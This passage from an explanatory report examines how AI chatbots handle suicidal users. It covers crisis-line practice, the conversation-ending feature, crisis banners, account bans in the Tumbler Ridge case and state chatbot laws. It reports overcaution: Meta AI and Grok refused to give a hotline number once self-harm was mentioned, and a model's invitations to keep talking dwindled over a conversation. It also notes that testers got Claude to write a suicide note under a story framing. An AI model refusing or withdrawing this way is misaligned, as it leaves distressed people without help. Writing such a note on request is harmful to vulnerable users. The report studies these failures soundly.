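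Both sides accept that rescue does harm, but they disagree about how many lives it saves and how many people it keeps from calling. Nobody has good numbers for either, because people who never call leave no record and a trial that withheld help from callers at random would be unethical. WHYY's *Social media posts voice concerns over 988 hotline* cites a finding that people sent to treatment involuntarily were more likely to attempt suicide than those who chose to go, but they may well have been at greater risk to begin with. Trans Lifeline reports good results from its approach but has not published a comparison.

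The case for sending help is strongest when an attempt is under way and the person can no longer act for themselves. It is much weaker when someone has described suicidal thoughts but is still talking. Stand with Trans' *Trans Lifeline Library* marks the lines that never send help without consent, so people can check before they choose one to call.

### Transfers, endings and abandonment

When a crisis line hands someone over to another helper, it tries to avoid a gap in support. In a *warm transfer*, the first helper stays until the second has made contact, often on a three-way call. If a worried mother rings 988 about her son, the counsellor may add him to the call and speak to him directly. After sending emergency services, the counsellor can stay on the line until they know the responders have arrived. If that isn't possible, the centre has to confirm the arrival another way, for example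 by asking the emergency dispatcher, the hospital or the person at risk.

Giving someone a phone number is much less reliable. Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2014), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, interviewed 376 suicidal callers and 278 other callers in crisis after their calls. Only about half of those who had received a mental health referral used any care afterward.

At the end of an ordinary call, the counsellor reviews the plan, checks what the caller will do next and offers follow-up where it would help. Both of them know that the conversation is ending and what comes after it.

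Some callers return often. *Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* estimates that 2.4% of Americans used 988 between July 2022 and December 2024, at a rate of 48.9 contacts per 1,000 people, or about two contacts per user. A small number call far more often, and centres commonly agree on a regular time or a set length for their calls so that every counsellor responds in the same way. But repeat callers can be in real danger. On 15.1% of the imminent-risk calls in the 2016 study, the counsellor knew that the same person had made such a call before.

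Crisis lines also get abusive callers. The counsellor usually names the behaviour, explains what the line is for, and hangs up after a warning if it continues. The caller can ring again. 988 counsellors have to ask about suicide in every conversation, so they should have asked before ending an abusive one.

Clinicians have a stricter duty not to abandon patients. In professional ethics and American malpractice law, *abandonment* means ending a patient's care while they still need it, without reasonable notice or help in finding someone else. Ni and Yang drew on this idea when they wrote about abrupt refusals by chatbots. The American Psychological Association's ethics code lets psychologists end therapy with a patient who threatens them, but in other cases it generally expects a closing discussion and suggestions of other providers. A psychiatrist who sends a suicidal patient to hospital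 has not abandoned them if the hospital takes over their care. 988's rules on imminent risk apply much the same principle to crisis counsellors, who may speak to someone only once.

### What an assistant can and cannot take over

An assistant can do much of this through conversation. It can acknowledge what the student wrote, ask directly about suicide and follow the answer with the Columbia questions. It can help fill in the six parts of a safety plan and suggest putting the means out of reach. It can also stay in the conversation while the student texts a friend or calls 988, which is as close as it can come to a warm transfer on its own. Whether current chatbots do these things well needs testing. The emergency-department trials are weak evidence here because clinicians made the plans and someone phoned the patients afterwards.

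A counsellor on the phone can hear slurred speech, crying or another voice in the room, and a clinician can see much more. The assistant has only what the person types, and a student who has already hurt themselves may write the same sentence as one who has not. Crisis lines also lose these signs when people text, which is one reason the question about harm today matters so much.

The assistant usually can't identify or locate the person. The 988 Lifeline has only partly solved this problem. It routes calls by approximate location and, as of March 2026, texts and chats by area code or zip code, which for a student may point to their parents' town. If responders cannot find one in seven of the people counsellors send them to, a company that has only an email address would probably do worse. Some companies have begun to alert relatives or the police, but the assistant itself cannot send an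 ambulance or consult a supervisor, and it won't get in touch the next day unless the company builds a way to do so.

An assistant also has no clinical duty. It holds no licence and the student is not its patient, so it can't abandon anyone in the professional sense. The student may still feel abandoned if the chat closes, and no supervisor will review the decision to close it within 72 hours.

Like Trans Lifeline's callers, the student might also ask whether anyone will be called if they say how they feel. A counsellor can answer from the line's policy, but an assistant can answer truthfully only if the company has told it what its monitor looks for and who is alerted when it fires.

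## Ending the conversation

Crisis counsellors may hang up on an abusive caller, but they try to stay with a suicidal caller until the danger has lessened or other help has arrived. A chat company can automatically end a conversation with a suicidal user seconds after the safety monitor fires. It can do this in several ways, which look quite different to the user.

### What the student would see

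If the monitor fires when the student asks for the goodbye letter, a *locked thread* lets the student read the earlier messages but not add to them. To keep talking, the student has to start over in a new chat.

A *blocked reply* removes one answer and leaves the conversation open. The student might see an error message in place of the letter, or see its first lines appear and then vanish. Without an explanation, they may assume a technical fault and send the request again.

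The assistant can also refuse the current message and every later one that mentions how the student feels. This is withdrawal rather than termination, because the student can still send messages, but they may not notice much difference since nothing they type gets them any help.

A *suspended account* shuts the student out of the whole service. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* explains that the company may tell users why it acted against them, and they can appeal by email or through support. An appeal is little use to someone who needs to talk at two in the morning. But OpenAI suspends accounts for breaking its rules, so the student is much less likely to lose theirs than someone who describes an attack on other people.

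### Anthropic's conversation-ending feature

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end a conversation and block further messages in it. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) presents this mainly as a precaution for the models' own welfare. The company doesn't know whether Claude has any moral status, but sees little downside in letting the model leave a distressing exchange in case it does. In tests before release, Opus 4 showed what Anthropic called apparent distress with users who wanted harmful content, such as sexual material involving minors or help with large-scale violence. It also tended to end simulated conversations of this kind when Anthropic gave it the ability.

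Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, when several attempts to redirect the user have failed and a productive exchange seems hopeless, or when the user explicitly asks it to. Anthropic also directs Claude not to end a conversation when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else.

Anthropic made the lock easy to get around. The user can start a new chat immediately, or edit one of their earlier messages and continue from there in a new branch. Anthropic kept the editing option so that people would not lose long conversations that matter to them. A student locked out of a conversation could rewrite their last message and keep the earlier turns, if they knew about the option and had the patience to use it.

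Under these rules, Claude decides when to end a conversation, and the separate monitor's alarm only brings up a banner. The student has not abused Claude or repeatedly pressed it for something harmful, and the letter is a reason to suspect imminent risk. A harder case is a suicidal user who is also abusive, perhaps because Claude has just declined to write the letter. The instruction on imminent risk should keep that chat open, but only if Claude recognises the risk behind the insults. 988's counsellors guard against missing that risk by asking everyone about suicide, but Anthropic's announcement does not require Claude to ask before it ends a chat.

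Anthropic called the feature an ongoing experiment, and the announcement names only Opus 4 and 4.1. Newer models have since come out. Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm covers Claude in general and does not mention ending conversations. It does call for Claude to remain supportive when users express distress, which would be hard to do after ending the chat. Neither document establishes that the exact 2025 instruction applies to current models.

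### When the chat stays open but the help stops

In December 2025, Hart, a reporter for the technology site The Verge, told several chatbots that he had been having thoughts of hurting himself, which was untrue, and asked for the number of a crisis line. *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers* reports that Meta AI withdrew, repeatedly answering, "I can't help you with this request at the moment." When Hart took out the mention of self-harm, it gave him numbers, but for Florida rather than London, where he was. The mention of self-harm, which made the request urgent, seems to have caused the refusal.

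A Meta spokesman called this a technical glitch and said the company had fixed it. Hart tried again and got local resources. Grok, xAI's chatbot, also refused because of the mention of self-harm, but pointed to an international suicide prevention association. At other times it refused and encouraged Hart to buy a subscription. ChatGPT and Gemini gave suitable numbers immediately.

One reporter's test cannot establish how common such refusals are, but it does suggest that a user can receive one the company never intended. The user has no way of knowing it was unintended. Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist at Stanford, told Hart that people in acute distress may give up, or take an unhelpful answer as another reason to feel hopeless.

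Withdrawal can also be gradual and polite. Judd, Vaz and colleagues, in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, examined OLMo-2-32b, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose code and training data are public. In July 2025, 43 American therapists, three of them still in training, played fictional clients who disclosed one risk factor for suicide in each message. There were seven factors:

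- a stressful life event
- hopelessness
- a diagnosis of depression
- a past stay in a psychiatric hospital
- past self-injury without suicidal intent
- past suicidal thoughts
- a past suicide attempt

The researchers created five fictional clients, each with the factors in a different random order, and the therapists put every message into their own words. After each reply, the therapist marked whether the model had named the risk, shown empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, given a specific resource, and invited the client to keep talking about the problem.

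Nearly all of the 829 replies showed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but only 41% gave a specific resource and 14% invited the client to continue. Invitations became rarer later in the conversation. Judd and colleagues estimated a 0.8% chance of an invitation when past self-injury came up in the seventh message, about a sixth of the chance when it came up in the first.

The invitations dwindled even as the model became more likely to name the risk, so a failure to notice the danger does not explain the decline. In a first message, the model acknowledged past self-injury 85% of the time but past suicidal thoughts only 27%. The odds that it would name the risk rose by 62% roughly every two turns. A reviewer who read the replies one at a time might well approve of most of them, since they are kind and recommend help. But over the whole conversation, the client would usually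 be advised to talk to somebody else and hardly ever be invited to keep talking.

Judd and colleagues regard this as a hazard in itself. Many people turn to a chatbot because they fear stigma, and a listener who pulls back after a disclosure may confirm that fear. Their study did not test this possibility, because therapists typed all the messages. It also used only five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors. Since every message added a factor, it is impossible to separate the effect of more disclosures from that of a longer conversation. OLMo-2-32b is also far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so these rates may not apply to them.

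Tang and colleagues come closer to measuring reactions, but their participants rated scenarios and recalled past refusals. Neither study randomly assigned people to a refusal or to a reply that kept the conversation going, so neither can show how a refusal affects people. Researchers could run such an experiment with volunteers who are not in crisis, but the volunteers' annoyance at losing a chatbot might not reliably predict how the student would feel.

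### The case for stopping

The argument for ending the conversation, which Adam Raine's family make in their lawsuit, is that continuing it can do harm. Locking the thread prevents further harmful replies at once, however badly the assistant has misread the user.

Blocking the reply keeps a harmful answer from the student just as closing the chat does, but still lets them respond. Neither measure undoes what the student has already read if the monitor fires late. Closing the chat also makes false alarms more harmful. Most alarms may be false, in which case the company would often close chats with novelists and people with long-standing depression.

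One advantage of locking the thread over blocking a reply is that the earlier conversation no longer influences the model's answers. A language model bases each answer on the conversation so far, so if a long exchange has drifted toward something harmful, later answers can continue in the same direction. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that safeguards weakened in long conversations modelled on how teenagers use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. But a new thread also loses everything the student has disclosed, so the company would have to carry the warning signs over, as OpenAI does with its safety summaries.

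Another argument is that ending the conversation could help people who find it hard to stop. VICE imagines a user who develops a god complex over 40 hours of chat, and points out that a human partner could have walked away. The comparison is plausible, but it doesn't show that the delusion would break if a chatbot left. Anthropic's feature also fits the problem poorly, because Claude may leave after persistent abuse or harmful requests, while someone absorbed in a delusion may be friendly throughout. If Claude did leave, they could open another chat within seconds.

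Common Sense Media also objects that chatbots end their replies with follow-up questions, which keep teenagers talking instead of referring them to human care. Judd and colleagues, by contrast, counted an invitation to continue as good practice. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the therapists were to count only invitations to talk further about the risk itself. "Do you want to tell me what happened tonight?" would qualify, but an offer to make the goodbye letter more moving would not, and it would be a good reason to interrupt the assistant.

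Some critics go further and argue that a faulty assistant is worse than none. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a study in which the paediatrician Ryan Brewster and colleagues examined 75 conversations with 25 popular chatbots. The conversations used three scenarios about teenagers in trouble, one involving self-harm. Alison Giovanelli, a clinical psychologist, told the magazine that chatbots do "very, very poorly" with adolescents in crisis.

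Chatbots may do worse in conversations where the user doesn't speak openly of suicide. *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (Axios, 2026) describes tests by the company Mpathic, for which 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The models generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases, and they did less well in a separate test on eating disorders, where they missed subtle signs. Common Sense Media found that chatbots had improved on explicit suicide and self-harm content, but judged them unsafe across the full range of mental health conditions.

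If that pattern holds, ending the chat whenever the monitor fires would cut off many of the conversations the assistant handles best, because explicit statements are also the easiest for a monitor to catch. Subtler conversations, where the assistant is more likely to fail, would often continue because the monitor had not fired.

Whether an assistant is worse than nothing also depends on what other support the person has. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) cites testimonials from people who credit ChatGPT with keeping them alive, including one reader who found it better than any hotline. Only survivors can write such accounts, whereas lawsuits begin with a death or an injury, so the two sources are skewed in opposite directions. The psychologist Vaile Wright told NPR that people feel they cannot turn to each other because they think they are a burden. The student's remark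 that everyone would be better off without them suggests the same belief, and they could easily take the assistant's ending the chat as agreement.

### Softer ways to stop

A company can have its assistant suggest a pause without closing the conversation. After several hours, the assistant might suggest sleep or a walk and add that the chat will still be there afterwards. This suits the compulsive user better than a lock does, because it gives them less to resist, and the novelist can keep working. But anyone can ignore the suggestion, and a person who is delusional probably will.

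If the assistant suggested a break straight after the disclosure, it could sound like a brush-off to the student and might leave them alone at the worst moment. The assistant would first have to ask whether they were safe. It would also need to use the break to connect them with someone, for example by encouraging them to wake a flatmate while the chat stays open.

If a company locks a thread, the assistant could first warn the student that the conversation is about to close, agree with them on what they will do next, and explain how to come back. This suggestion is inferred from how crisis-line counsellors end calls, and a warning from software may not reassure people as a counsellor's does.

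### Banning an account: the Tumbler Ridge case

Suspending an account is the most complete way for a company to end a conversation, but it may not keep the person away. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes a lawsuit according to which OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. The user opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. In February 2026, according to the authorities, the 18-year-old user killed two relatives at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide.

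O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to the Canadian government that human reviewers had considered referring the account to the police, but had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, yet it discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public. The ban had therefore not stopped the attacker from using ChatGPT, and OpenAI had not known that someone it had reason to worry about was still using it.

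The plaintiffs allege instead that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended alerting the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that public relations played any part in the decision. Sam Altman has apologised to the town for the failure to alert the police. Thirty people who were present at the shooting sued on 2 September 2026, and Jamaica Observer's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026) reports that the province sued on 21 September. None of this shows that calling the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack eight months later.

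By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can make a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it were discovered under the new rules. The company also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, objected that these commitments were voluntary and that OpenAI had not yet provided a plan for carrying them out.

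OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes what now happens when a conversation is flagged for violence. Trained staff review the conversation in context. If they find a serious enough breach, OpenAI may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. OpenAI doesn't share most bans with third parties, but it notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. For users at risk of self-harm, the post describes support and crisis resources rather than bans.

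If a company suspended the student's account, it could repeat the mistake it made in Tumbler Ridge. The student might register again with another email address or stop confiding in anyone, and either way the company would know less about them than before the alarm.

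## Showing a fixed message with crisis resources

A fixed message tells the student how to reach help and, unlike a locked thread or a banned account, lets the conversation continue. Ajmani and colleagues note that most technology for people in crisis does little more than refer them to a hotline. Companies like this response because they write the message once, clinicians and lawyers can check every word, and it costs almost nothing to show.

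### In place of the reply, or beside it

A company can show a fixed message instead of the assistant's reply. When the student asks for the goodbye letter, they get a stored paragraph that expresses concern, declines the request and gives the number of the 988 crisis line. If the student answers and the monitor fires again, they see the same paragraph.

The message can also appear as a banner above or below the conversation, so the student sees the crisis number and the assistant still answers what they wrote.

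The clear advantage of replacing the assistant's reply with a fixed message is that the message can't contain a harmful letter, even if the assistant would have written one. A decent fixed message is also better than an error message when a classifier blocks a reply. But each false alarm then leaves somebody without an answer, and most alarms may be false.

If the monitor only adds a banner, a false alarm barely interrupts the novelist, but the assistant's reply has to be safe by itself. In Common Sense Media's *Claude*, a 2026 review for parents, testers got Claude to write a realistic suicide note by presenting it as part of a story. The family of Jonathan Gavalas is suing Google, alleging that its assistant, Gemini, encouraged his suicide. According to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards*, Google responded that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred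 him to a crisis hotline "many times". Both accounts could be accurate, as in the Raine case, because an assistant can refer someone to a hotline and still write something harmful.

The assistant can also include the crisis line number in a reply it writes itself, as OpenAI trains ChatGPT to do. The reply then fits the conversation better, but the model may leave the number out. In the test by Judd and colleagues, most replies named no specific resource. In *DistressBench* (2026), conversations that failed the resource criteria had usually pointed to help, but only in general terms. A banner avoids this problem because its number does not depend on what the model writes.

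### What the message needs

The crisis line number has to work where the person is. When Hart, in London, asked Meta AI for a crisis line, it gave him numbers for Florida. Software can usually guess the country from the internet connection, but the guess fails for a student who is abroad or uses a VPN. The message should therefore also have a link for choosing another country.

Helpline numbers also go out of date. ThroughLine, a company that maintains a worldwide directory of helplines, supplies the listings for both ChatGPT and Claude. Its *Connect your global community to real-time crisis support in 100+ countries* claims that half the information on some commonly used helpline sites is out of date, and that the company checks its own entries with each service directly. ThroughLine sells an alternative to those sites, so its estimate deserves some caution, but few software companies could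 keep track of more than a thousand services themselves. However, sharing one directory means that an error in it could mislead users of two of the largest assistants.

The message should let the person call or text a crisis line with one tap. Someone who shares a flat may not want others to overhear a call. In a trial by the peer-support app Koko, discussed below, about three times as many people reported using a text line as reported using a suicide hotline.

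Plain wording matters more than warmth. The message should make clear what caused it, whether the conversation can go on, and what will happen if the person makes contact. Many people fear that a counsellor will send the police, and a bare phone number does nothing about that fear. For the student, a banner might read:

> This message comes from an automatic check. You can keep writing here. If you are thinking about suicide, you can text or call 988 now. It's free, and you don't have to give your name. A counsellor will listen, ask whether you are safe and help you plan what to do next. They send emergency services without your agreement only as a last resort.

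The final sentence is less soothing than a promise of complete confidentiality, but it is true. Discovering that such a promise was false could put someone off crisis lines permanently.

The company also needs a rule for how often to show the banner. People stop reading it or start to resent it if it appears after every message, but if it appears only once, it may be far up the page when the student needs it. Keeping a small link on the screen, and showing the full banner again only when the danger seems to have increased, would solve most of this.

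### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini show

OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes a small message that appears when the company's systems detect possible distress, either in what the user types or in a page they open in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. Claude shows a banner that users can dismiss, and using or ignoring it doesn't affect their account, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes Google's April 2026 redesign of the display in Gemini.

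| Assistant | What appears | Ways to make contact | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A small message headed "Help is available" or "Just checking in" | One click to a local helpline | No rule on OpenAI's help page |
| Claude | A banner with helplines, sometimes with a safety plan | Phone, text or online chat | Does not return for about two hours |
| Gemini | A "Help is available" panel, with a simpler version for a possible suicide or self-harm crisis | One touch to chat, call, text or open the hotline's website | Stays available for the rest of the conversation |

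Claude's two-hour interval between banners keeps the novelist from seeing one on every page of the chapter. But if the student dismisses the banner at two o'clock and feels much worse at three, only Claude itself can bring up the helpline again. Gemini's option to seek help stays available, although Engadget noticed that the panel also has a dismiss button, and Google did not explain in its announcement what remains on the screen after someone uses it.

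OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages explain what a person nervous about calling a crisis line would want to know: the lines are free, callers can stay anonymous, and a counsellor who fears for someone's immediate safety will try to work with them before involving anyone else. These are good answers, but someone in crisis is unlikely to look for them on a help page. The banner should include at least the sentence about when counsellors involve emergency services.

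Claude's banner may also offer a safety plan, which takes about five minutes to fill in on the website of Koko, now a nonprofit. The plan gives people something to do immediately, even if they don't want to talk to a stranger. Koko does not see their conversations with Claude. Anthropic advises people to make the plan when they feel a little steadier and to contact a helpline or emergency services in a crisis, so for the student the helpline would come first.

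### Whether people use the numbers

None of these three companies reports on its page how many people tap the banner or reach a counsellor. The best evidence is older and comes from Koko.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested whether a short extra step would lead more people to use crisis services. The trial took place on Koko, an app where users posted about stressful situations and helped each other see them differently. Between August and September 2017, the app randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions. A classifier checked every post for signs of a crisis, and three moderators reviewed the cases in which it was less than 95% confident. Together they identified 1,580 people showing such signs.

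All 1,580 saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. In the control group, that was all. In the other group, Koko's bot also asked, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" Only 21.8% answered "very likely". The app let them carry on and offered the rest a menu of common reasons for not making contact:

| Reason | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| They only wanted someone to chat with | 53.1% |
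| They were afraid of a police visit | 42.5% |
| They felt their thoughts were too intense to share | 30.7% |
| They distrusted professionals | 19.7% |
| They had no phone | 13.7% |

When a user tapped a reason, Koko showed two or three sentences that acknowledged the worry and corrected any misconception behind it. It told users who were worried about the police, for instance, that rescues without consent happen in less than 1% of cases. Drapeau's later figures for 988 imply a similar rate.

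Koko sent everyone a follow-up question five hours later. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the group with the extra step had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the control group. On these figures, Koko would have to show the step to about 11 people for one more to use a service.

But only 41.3% answered. If everyone who didn't answer had used none of the resources, the rates would be 20.5% and 16.1%, and the step would produce one more contact for every 23 people it reached. People at high risk were slightly less likely to answer, though this could be due to chance. The results also rely on self-reports rather than crisis line records, and Morris co-founded Koko.

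Since every participant saw the list, the trial cannot show how many people would have contacted a service without it. It does show that some people who are willing to contact a service don't do so when given only a list, and that adding a few sentences can lead some of them to do it. Jaroszewski and colleagues could not tell which part of the added step worked. Just asking people how likely they were to use the numbers may have made them more likely to use them.

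A company should be careful about treating a dismissed banner as proof of a false alarm. Of the people Koko flagged, 281 replied that they were not in a crisis. Among those in this group who answered the follow-up, 40.7% reported using a crisis service anyway. Some may have played down their distress at first, perhaps for fear of the police, and others may have answered the follow-up carelessly.

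Evidence from search engines and social media is thinner. Many platforms show hotline numbers when someone searches for a word such as "suicide". Cohen, Dobias and colleagues observe in *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (2023) that there is little research on what young people do next. Ajmani and colleagues cite earlier work in which referrals in search results did little to increase helpline use, and few people used a hotline shown without regard to their situation. They also describe a more promising experiment on Tumblr, in which a search about self-harm or suicide brought up a short self-help exercise that reduced self-hatred.

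A referral might even do harm, though the evidence for this is weak. *Impact of online mental health screening tools on help seeking* tracked the searches people made after using online mental health questionnaires. People whose questionnaire referred them to in-person care made searches showing suicidal intent at 1.7 times the rate of the others. The study did not assign people to questionnaires at random, so those in the worst state may have chosen sites that offered a referral.

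For chatbots, the closest evidence is about how people generally seek help. Of the 53 people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed, 52.8% had never tried a helpline, and only three said they would often or always be likely to use one. All 53 had turned to a chatbot in a crisis, so the sample excludes people who went straight to a helpline. But the wider public does not rely much on helplines either. In *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults*, 17.5% of those who had sought help in a crisis had contacted 988, while 53.2% had gone to a health care provider and 39.8% to family or friends. A message that offers only a hotline therefore leaves out the help most people choose. It could also suggest that the student wake a flatmate or text someone they trust.

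### How the message feels

For *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people aged 17 to 60, in eight countries, about using chatbots for their mental health. Most described the chatbot as patient, kind and non-judgemental. Most had also run into its guardrails, such as a prewritten warning or a redirection to professionals, and found that these broke their sense of safety. Li, who was 18, felt rejected after showing strong emotion: "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people".

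Another participant, A.D., began to avoid certain subjects after the system flagged one of his messages and he could not work out why. If the student learns which words bring up the script, they may start avoiding them too, and the monitor may not fire again.

Anna, who was 24, told a chatbot that she had already called her local crisis line and that it had not helped. The chatbot kept referring her back to professionals. A fixed message would do the same, because it stays the same whatever the person has just written. At a minimum, a company should detect when someone has already tried the number and offer something else.

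Participants disliked referrals that ended the exchange, but the interviews do not show that referrals should be avoided altogether. Participants also asked for better safety guardrails. One woman spoke approvingly of how her chatbot encouraged her to talk to her therapist whenever things got too dark, and another participant said that using a chatbot had helped him start therapy. The sample was small, most participants were already enthusiastic about chatbots, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Siddals and colleagues also did not compare a replacement script with a banner, so the finding applies mainly to messages that displace or interrupt the reply.

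Later research supports the same conclusion. The professionals interviewed by Tang and colleagues expected that a refusal would deepen hopelessness. In *Practitioner Perspectives on the Uses of Generative AI Chatbots in Mental Health*, a practitioner who had watched a chatbot respond to a suicidal user complained that "all he was left with was a phone number". She would have preferred the chatbot to connect him to the crisis line.

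People can find a scripted response cold even when it comes from a person. The young adults in *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, who had all had suicidal thoughts, described text-line counsellors as repetitive and too quick to offer resources. One compared the experience to an automated customer-service chat. So replacing software with a person will not be enough if the person also recites a list of resources.

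Complaints on user forums provide examples but are weak evidence, since satisfied users rarely post. *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a post on OpenAI's forum, is typical. Its writer had been describing past events, not asking for help, and each hotline prompt made them angrier. They wanted to be able to turn the prompts off and report mistakes. A report button seems harmless, but an off switch is riskier because someone could turn the prompts off when calm and need them a month later.

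Better evidence would require experiments on people in distress, which are hard to run ethically. downes.ca quotes criticism of an experiment that Koko ran as "nonhuman subjects research", which deprived participants of some of the usual protections. Experts called it anything from "distasteful" to "inexcusable". Morris replied that social media companies do too little for people at risk, and that these people might not have taken part if asked for informed consent.

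### Tessa, a script that went wrong

Writing replies in advance does not guarantee that they stay safe. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was about to close its human-staffed helpline while continuing to offer a chatbot called Tessa. Psychologists had built Tessa to help prevent eating disorders by taking users through a programme of prewritten messages. At the end of May the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had given her dieting advice, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took it offline within days.

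The advice probably did not come from the original script. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, had added a generative AI feature, and NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the charity. NEDA believed it was offering a fixed set of expert-approved replies, but Cass had changed the product after the experts approved it.

The original script had weaknesses too. Tessa's developers reviewed an earlier pilot and found that the chatbot had praised a user for recognising their good qualities just after the user had listed things they hated about themselves. The script had only one reply at that point, written for a positive answer. A crisis script can make the same mistake if it thanks the student for reaching out when they have just written that they will not call anyone. It is safer to use wording that makes sense whatever the person wrote, and to retest the whole product whenever any part of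 it changes.

NEDA's visitors were also losing the human staff behind the chatbot. A crisis message depends even more on people being available to help, because it only refers users to them. Anthropic warns that callers may have to wait when demand is high. Google has promised $30 million over three years to help crisis lines around the world expand.

### What the law requires

Some American states now require the referral, mainly through laws on companion chatbots. Some of these laws define the term broadly. California's definition covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which could describe a general-purpose assistant too.

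The California Legislature's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, which took effect in January 2026, bars a company from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis line or similar service if they express suicidal thoughts. The company must also publish details of the protocol on its website. From July 2027, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), it must report each year how many of these notifications it issued.

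New York's law has been in force since 5 November 2025. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a law firm's survey, the law requires companies to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to refer users to crisis services. Companies must also regularly remind users that they are talking to an AI.

Washington's governor signed HB 2225 in March 2026, and BakerHostetler's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the required protocol must include reasonable ways to identify suicidal thoughts or self-harm, a response that refers the user to crisis resources, and measures against content that encourages self-harm or describes how to do it. The response can be "automated or human-mediated", so a banner qualifies. As in California, companies must disclose their referrals.

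Oregon's SB 1546 also requires a referral, but it goes further. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), companies must follow clinical best practice for additional interventions if the user continues to express suicidal thoughts after the referral. Both Oregon and Washington let individuals sue.

By mid-2026, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counted 12 states with companion chatbot laws. Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* found that all 12 laws it compared require companies to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and make a referral. Several extend this requirement to other dangers, including eating disorders, severe emotional crises and violence towards others.

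These laws set a useful minimum, because a company can no longer ignore suicidal messages and blame the user for not looking up a number. But a notice may satisfy the referral requirement without helping anyone. California's clause on notifications does not require the company to find out whether the person contacted a crisis service, or to explain what happens on a call. It also does not stop the assistant from refusing everything the student writes after the banner appears, as long as the company also prevents harmful content.

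The yearly counts have a similar limit. If California's rule had applied to Koko's trial, the company would have reported how many people saw the list, not the much smaller number who said they had used it. A company could also raise its count by lowering its monitor's threshold, which would show the banner to more people who don't need it, such as novelists.

Suppose the student dismisses the banner and writes again that everyone would be better off without them. Of the four laws described here, only Oregon's explicitly requires the company to do more after making the referral.

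## Handing over to a person

If the student dismisses the banner and keeps writing, the company can connect them with a person instead of asking them to find one. That person could be a crisis counsellor, a clinician who works for the service, a friend or relative, or an emergency responder. Each needs different information about the student and takes a different amount of time to reach them.

| Who arrives | What the company must know | How long it takes | What the assistant can do during the wait |
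|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis counsellor in the same window | The user's language and country | Minutes if a counsellor is free, longer if there is a queue | Keep talking, and be honest about the wait |
| The service's own clinician | Who the patient is and how to reach them | Minutes if staff watch the alarms | Keep talking, and offer a crisis line as well |
| Friend or relative | A name and contact details, given in advance | Up to an hour or more, plus the time before the person sees the alert | Help the user contact that person directly |
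| Emergency services | Where the user is at that moment | Depends on the place | Stay in the conversation until responders arrive |

The last column is an inference from what crisis-line counsellors do while help is on its way.

Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins University, suggested to NPR that a trained person could "jump into the conversation" and ask what is going on. This would be the closest thing to a warm transfer, because the student would not have to go anywhere or explain everything again. ChatGPT links to crisis lines instead. OpenAI describes these as independent organisations and says it neither monitors nor takes part in their conversations. This separation protects the student's privacy, but the counsellor who answers will not have read any of the 14 earlier turns.

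The wait for a counsellor depends on staffing. In 2020, before 988 launched, the national lifeline could respond to only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts, according to figures cited in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023). The paper also describes how Crisis Text Line, an American text service, used machine learning to move high-risk texters up its queue. Their median wait fell from eight minutes to three, although a quarter still waited 11 minutes or more.

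A chat company seldom knows where a user is, so emergency services are more likely to reach someone at risk of self-harm through a person who does know, such as their mother or a counsellor who has asked them.

### Services with their own clinicians

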